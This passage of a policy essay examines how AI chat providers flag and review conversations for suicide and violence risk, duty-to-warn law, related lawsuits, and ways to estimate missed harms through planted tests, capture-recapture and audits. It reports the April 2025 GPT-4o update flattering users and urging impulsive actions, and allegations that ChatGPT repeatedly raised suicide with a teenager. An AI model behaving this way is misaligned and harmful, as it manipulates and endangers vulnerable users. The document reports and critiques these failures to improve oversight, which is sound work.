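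In Case A, after the stronger model has checked the flags, reviewers receive the cases of about 115,000 people with suicidal plans each week and 20,000 without. If the provider called the police about all of them, officers would visit 20,000 people a week who had no such plans. If one in 20 of the flagged users had named a trusted contact and the provider alerted them all, it would send about 6,700 alerts a week, of which 1,000 would be mistaken. A mistaken alert to a sister would be awkward, but it would rarely do lasting harm. Human review should reduce the number of both mistaken police visits and mistaken alerts.

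Under this policy, however, nobody will be sent to help an adult who has started a suicide attempt, has named no contact and ignores the helpline, even if a reviewer is reading the conversation at that moment. A narrow exception for an attempt in progress seems justified. It would preferably send an ambulance or a crisis team, where one exists, instead of the police.

The distinction between self-harm and harm to others also doesn't work when someone threatens both. The Brazilian farmer talked about suicide and about his son, and OpenAI reported him to the authorities once a child was at risk.

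In Case B, the librarian needs to know about her tablets, and her family and the police do not. Once the provider has found the pattern, it can message the affected users to say that the assistant's advice was unsafe and urge them to speak to a doctor before changing anything. The message would reveal the librarian's illness, so the provider should send it inside her account and not to an email address she may share with someone.

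### Whether a provider has a duty to warn

The closest legal precedent is about therapists. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

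Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's supreme court ruled that therapists can have a duty to people who are not their patients. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The duty is broader than making referrals. Tarasoff's psychologist had contacted the police, but she was still killed.

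US law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The court made an exception because of the "special relationship" between a therapist and a patient. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families could argue that a provider has a similar relationship with its users. People confide in assistants much as they do in therapists, and OpenAI can close an account or contact the police. Its staff had read this user's messages and considered referring them to the police. OpenAI also tells the public that it reports imminent threats.

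Therapists and reviewers work under very different conditions, however. A therapist has trained for years, sees perhaps a few dozen patients and can ask them follow-up questions, while a reviewer has a few minutes to read a stranger's transcript. California also narrowed the duty by statute in the 1980s, so that a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter never identified a victim to ChatGPT, a therapist who had heard the same words might not have been liable. OpenAI's current policy goes further than California requires of therapists, because a user can qualify for referral without mentioning a target.

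One precedent for companies is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman claimed that a networking site for models had failed to warn her about two men who used the site to find victims. She alleged that the company already knew about them. A federal appeals court held that her claim was not blocked by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn her, a question the Tumbler Ridge suits also raise.

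Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect their therapist to report them, and therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous. The exact figure is uncertain because states differ in many ways that are hard to control for. The same thing could easily happen with AI assistants, since a dangerous user who knows about the referral policy can switch to an unreadable mode in seconds.

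### What the statutes require

Laws on emergency disclosure mostly permit it but do not require it. The US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give the contents of messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The act dates from 1986, and it is unclear how far it covers conversations with an AI assistant. Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, also permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The organisation must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, if they are alive. This notice could interfere with a police investigation.

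Two of the first US state laws on companion chatbots, New York's and California's, require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes directing them to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, both before the shooting. California will also collect annual figures on how often companies make these referrals, starting in July 2027. Neither law requires a company to tell the police that a user may hurt someone else.

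Canada first responded to the shooting by negotiating with OpenAI. Federal ministers met the company on 24 February, and two days later it promised them the police contact, stronger detection of banned users, and regular checks of its software's thresholds. These commitments are useful, but O'Leary's letter includes no penalty for breaking them and does not bind any other provider.

### The liability that comes with looking

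The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give providers a new reason not to monitor conversations. The suits depend heavily on a decision that OpenAI faced only because it was scanning conversations for violence. US negligence law can discourage monitoring further, because someone who volunteers to protect others may become liable for doing it carelessly, especially if people relied on the protection.

The worry can be overstated, because bad publicity and the prospect of new laws also push providers to monitor conversations. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the shooting. A smaller company with less public attention might decide differently.

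Child protection is one model. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but not to search for it, and limits their liability for reporting. The definition is reasonably clear, and the reports go to a single national centre. OpenAI sent that centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, while it has disclosed a few hundred referrals of all other kinds.

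A similar rule for violence would work less well. A reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image, but whether a message is a threat depends on what the user meant. If the law punished a provider for every missed attacker and never for a false report, the hypothetical service would be safest reporting to the police all 277 users its reviewers see each week. Two hundred of them would be innocent, and the police would soon start ignoring the reports.

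It would be better for the law to judge how the provider made the decision. A provider would be protected if trained people had read the conversation in context, applied a published standard and written down their reasons, whether or not they referred the case. It would have no protection if it never looked at conversations, ignored its own flags, reported people recklessly, or held back the parts of a conversation that counted in the user's favor. OpenAI might still have lost the Tumbler Ridge cases under such a rule, depending on what its reviewers saw in June 2025 and what they wrote down.

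## Measuring which harms the arrangement misses

A provider can count the cases its reviewers confirm but not the people they miss. If reviewers on the invented service confirm that 112,500 people had suicidal plans in one week, the provider can't tell from that number whether another 10,000 or 100,000 went unnoticed. It has to estimate the rest, and it needs several methods because each one misses some kinds of harm.

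### Planting test conversations

The most direct method is to put known cases into the system and see how many the provider finds.

1. Clinicians write 200 conversations that show suicidal planning, in the words their patients tend to use.
2. Testers type them into the assistant from ordinary accounts over several weeks, so that reviewers can't tell them from real ones.
3. Someone outside the safety team keeps the list and steps in before a reviewer alerts a trusted contact or calls an ambulance.
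4. That person counts the test conversations in which a reviewer recognised the danger.

If reviewers recognise 150 of the 200, recall is 75 percent, plus or minus 6 points of sampling error. Combined with the 112,500 confirmed cases, this suggests that 139,000 to 163,000 people had suicidal plans and that the provider missed 26,000 to 51,000 of them.

The tests also show which stage missed each case. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of the 200 cases, the stronger model forwards 153 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 150. Better training for reviewers could then catch at most three more cases, while a better second check could catch up to 27 more.

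The result holds only for conversations that resemble the tests. Suppose half the tests state a plan openly and half only hint at one, and the provider finds 95 percent of the open ones and 55 percent of the hints, for a recall of 75 percent. If four out of five real users with such a plan only hint at it, recall in practice is 63 percent.

The length of a test matters too. Edelson PC filed the *First Amended Complaint* on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. It cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. Those tests measured the model's replies, not whether anyone noticed the user, but a provider that planted only short test messages could similarly overestimate how many harms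 it detects.

For Case C, a tester would have to play one user for 45 days, so the provider could run only a few such tests. For Case B, nobody can write the test because nobody has named the harm. The provider could instead ask outside doctors to invent a new pattern of bad advice, add a few hundred made-up conversations containing it to the data its analysts study, and wait three months to see if anyone notices. Ten such exercises would be expensive and give only a rough estimate. If analysts noticed three of the ten patterns, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

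### Comparing two ways of finding cases

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. A provider can estimate the total number of harms in the same way, using two channels such as automatic flags and complaints. It counts the confirmed cases from each over the same period, then checks which cases appear in both.

Suppose flags find 400 cases of some harm, complaints find 100, and 40 are in both. The flags caught 40 of the 100 cases that people complained about, or 40 percent. If they also caught 40 percent of all cases, the total is 1,000. The two channels together found 460 different cases, so the provider missed 540. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 770 to 1,200.

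The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a flagged case is no more likely than any other to lead to a complaint. This is often false, because an obvious case is easier both for software to flag and for a sister to notice. In the table below, the channels are independent within each column, but both catch a larger share of the obvious cases.

| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | All cases |
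|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Found by flags | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Found by complaints | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Found by both | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The provider sees the same 400, 100 and 40 as before and again estimates a total of 1,000, but there are 1,500 cases and it has missed 1,040. It could correct this by doing the calculation separately for each column, although an overlap of only four subtle cases would make that estimate very unreliable.

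The formula can also overestimate the total. If flagged users see a helpline and feel no need to complain, fewer cases appear in both channels. With 20 such cases instead of 40, the formula would give a total of 2,000.

Providers can find it difficult to match cases that reach them through different channels. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for an anonymous woman in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that in November she told the company he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. If a provider files the deactivation under weapons and her report under harassment, it may not realise that both concern the same man.

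A random sample of conversations makes the best second channel because it doesn't depend on what the software flagged. If staff read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations a week, they would read about 156 from Case A in a year. If the software had flagged 117 of those, its recall would be about 75 percent. Staff may miss cases too, and subtle ones are the most likely to be missed by both staff and software.

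The same sample would include only about one Case B conversation in a year. Flags and complaints would probably find none, and the formula would then divide zero by zero. For Case C, the method can at best estimate how many violent users the provider misses overall, not whether this particular man is among them.

### Working back from known harms

Some missed cases come to light later through lawsuits, press reports or coroners' findings. For each one, the provider can work through four questions:

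1. What records existed when the harm began?
2. Which of them would have shown it first?
3. Who was allowed to read that record, and did anyone?
4. If somebody read it, why did they not act?

Different reasons for missing a harm call for different fixes. If the record no longer existed, the provider may need to keep conversations longer. If nobody had permission to read it, the access rules may be too strict. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, reviewers had read the conversations, so the problem was the threshold for telling the police.

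The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a good example because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

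The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Khaleej Times reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

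Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told reporters that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and it believes this made the model more agreeable. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so the training and the check shared a weakness, as two channels do when both miss subtle cases.

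A trial's average result can also miss harm to a small share of users. Suppose the update harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 20,000 users would include about two of them, who would barely affect the average. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* cites 500 million weekly users, and the same rate of harm among them would affect 50,000 people.

The earliest warning probably came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Reading the senders' conversations, with their permission, might have revealed the problem a month before the April launch.

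OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the release, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more weight, try some updates on volunteers first, and block a launch over the model's behaviour even if the trial results looked good. These changes were sensible, but the restored version, from March, was also too flattering by Altman's own account, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. In October, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, so the pressure to favour popular updates remained.

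Hindsight makes the testers' warning look more decisive than it may have been, since they might have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. A provider should record every objection before a launch, including those it overrules, and later check how often the testers were right.

### What the suicide lawsuits allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In February, a judge grouped their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, with 11 others (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

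The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The number flagged each week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, showed what he was about to use, but the systems allegedly scored its self-harm risk at 0 percent. They also allege that the systems never stopped a conversation.

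OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points to risk factors he described as dating from years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This and the alleged flags could both be true, but a provider that counted only helpline messages would have recorded more than 100 successes.

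If the alleged scores are accurate, the useful record existed months before the user died, but perhaps nobody was assigned to read it. A rule that referred any user with 20 flagged messages in a week to a reviewer would have caught him by April. A rule that judged each message separately would have caught him earlier with a 90 percent threshold, but would have missed the final photograph.

The lawsuits may eventually show what employees saw. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside strict product liability. If the courts agree, the families would have to prove carelessness, so evidence of ignored flags would matter more.

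Cases that reach court are a poor guide to the rest. The Raines point out in their complaint that ChatGPT's part in their son's death would have stayed hidden if the family had not searched his devices. New York Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. There may be many more whose families never looked. In Case B, if the librarian had a fatal seizure, a coroner might record that she had stopped taking her tablets but not ask who had reassured her.

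### Letting outsiders check dismissed flags

Reviewers who dismissed a flag are badly placed to judge whether they were right. An outside auditor can draw a random sample of dismissed cases and have two clinicians judge each one without seeing the original decision, with a third to settle disagreements. The auditor then compares the clinicians' judgements with the reviewers' decisions and checks the access log for changes or gaps.

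On the invented service, reviewers dismiss about 22,200 flagged users a week. If the auditor examines 400 of them and finds that 40 had suicidal plans, reviewers are wrongly dismissing about 2,200 people a week. At five minutes each, two clinicians could read all 400 in under a week.

The auditor should also sample the nearly one million flags a week that the stronger model drops before any person sees them. Eight real cases in a sample of 400 would be a much lower error rate, only 2 percent, but would mean about 20,000 people a week. Neither sample would include anyone the classifier never flagged, so the auditor also needs to sample some unflagged conversations.

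Reversed decisions are worth checking separately. In the stalking lawsuit, the woman alleges that OpenAI rejected the man's appeal after "carefully reviewing" his account, then restored it the next day and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. At least one of those decisions was wrong. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The woman had not seen his chats when she sued, so we can't tell from her complaint what a reviewer should have noticed.

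An auditor would need the company's emails as well as its safety log. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first told of the situation. But the complaint quotes an OpenAI support email from the previous November that called a woman's report "extremely serious and troubling". The judge ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to her lawyers.

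Auditing reduces privacy because more strangers read conversations, including those of people wrongly flagged. An auditor who depends on the provider for future work may also judge it too leniently, though the contract can help with this. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic could review their findings only for user privacy, details that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. Auditors could work on similar terms, but they would need to read individual conversations, which those researchers could not do. The pilot's own audit tested whether published clusters exposed anyone and did not check for harms Anthropic had missed.

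### What a provider should publish

Most people will never see an audit log, so they have to judge the provider from the figures it publishes. The table lists the most useful figures alongside what OpenAI publishes.

| Figure | What it would help outsiders judge | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, by subject and language | How much the software picks up, and from whom | EU enforcement actions, by type of violation and how OpenAI detected it |
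| Human reviews and dismissals | How many people's chats staff open, and how often for nothing | No total on its transparency page |
| Emergency accesses, and how many a later check found unjustified | Whether exceptions have become routine | No total on its transparency page |
| Referrals and their outcomes | Whether the threshold is too high or too low | A count for one quarter, without outcomes |
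| Errors found by tests, samples and audits | How many cases the provider misses | No total on its transparency page |
| Appeals and reversals | How often the provider punishes the wrong people | EU complaints about its decisions |

OpenAI's transparency page leads with government requests and reports of child sexual exploitation. Both are worth publishing, but neither shows how many people's chats OpenAI's reviewers opened or how many users in danger the company missed.

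The EU figures come from reports on content moderation that the Digital Services Act requires from online services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows why such figures need careful definitions. OpenAI files warnings to users under "suspension", so a reader could think it had cut off people it had only warned. It also counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several, such as removing the content and closing the account.

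The act also requires indicators of how accurate a company's automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. This is closer to what outsiders need, but the duty covers only moderation of illegal content and content that breaks the provider's rules. The librarian produced neither kind of content, and the harmful advice came from the assistant. The act requires yearly independent audits only of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Those audits check compliance with the act, which could include how a company assesses risks to users' health. They don't have to estimate how many people in danger the company's reviewers missed.

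California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires companies to report a yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

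A count of referrals is easy to misread. If the hypothetical service showed a helpline to everyone its classifier flagged, it would report about 59 million referrals a year, 88 percent of them to people with no suicidal plans. A worse classifier could produce even more. Adam Raine alone might have added more than 100 referrals to the total. Daily Journal notes that the law also requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods" but gives no guidance on which methods qualify.

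According to a California Legislature analysis, one version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often their chatbots raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. The final law requires none of these. Counting how often chatbots raised suicide would have been especially useful because it measures what the assistant does, not only what users bring to it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times to their son, six times as often as he did.

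Providers have reason to resist publishing their errors, since people suing them would quote the figures. A company that searched hard for missed cases would also look worse than one that barely searched. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large provider to run the same planted tests and to report how many conversations it sampled along with how many errors it found.

The usual totals would not include Case B while it remained undiscovered. A provider should therefore also publish each new kind of harm it discovers, how it found out, and how long the harm had been going on. If the first report always came from a journalist or a neurologist, outsiders would know that the provider's own staff were not finding new harms, even if its suicide figures looked good.
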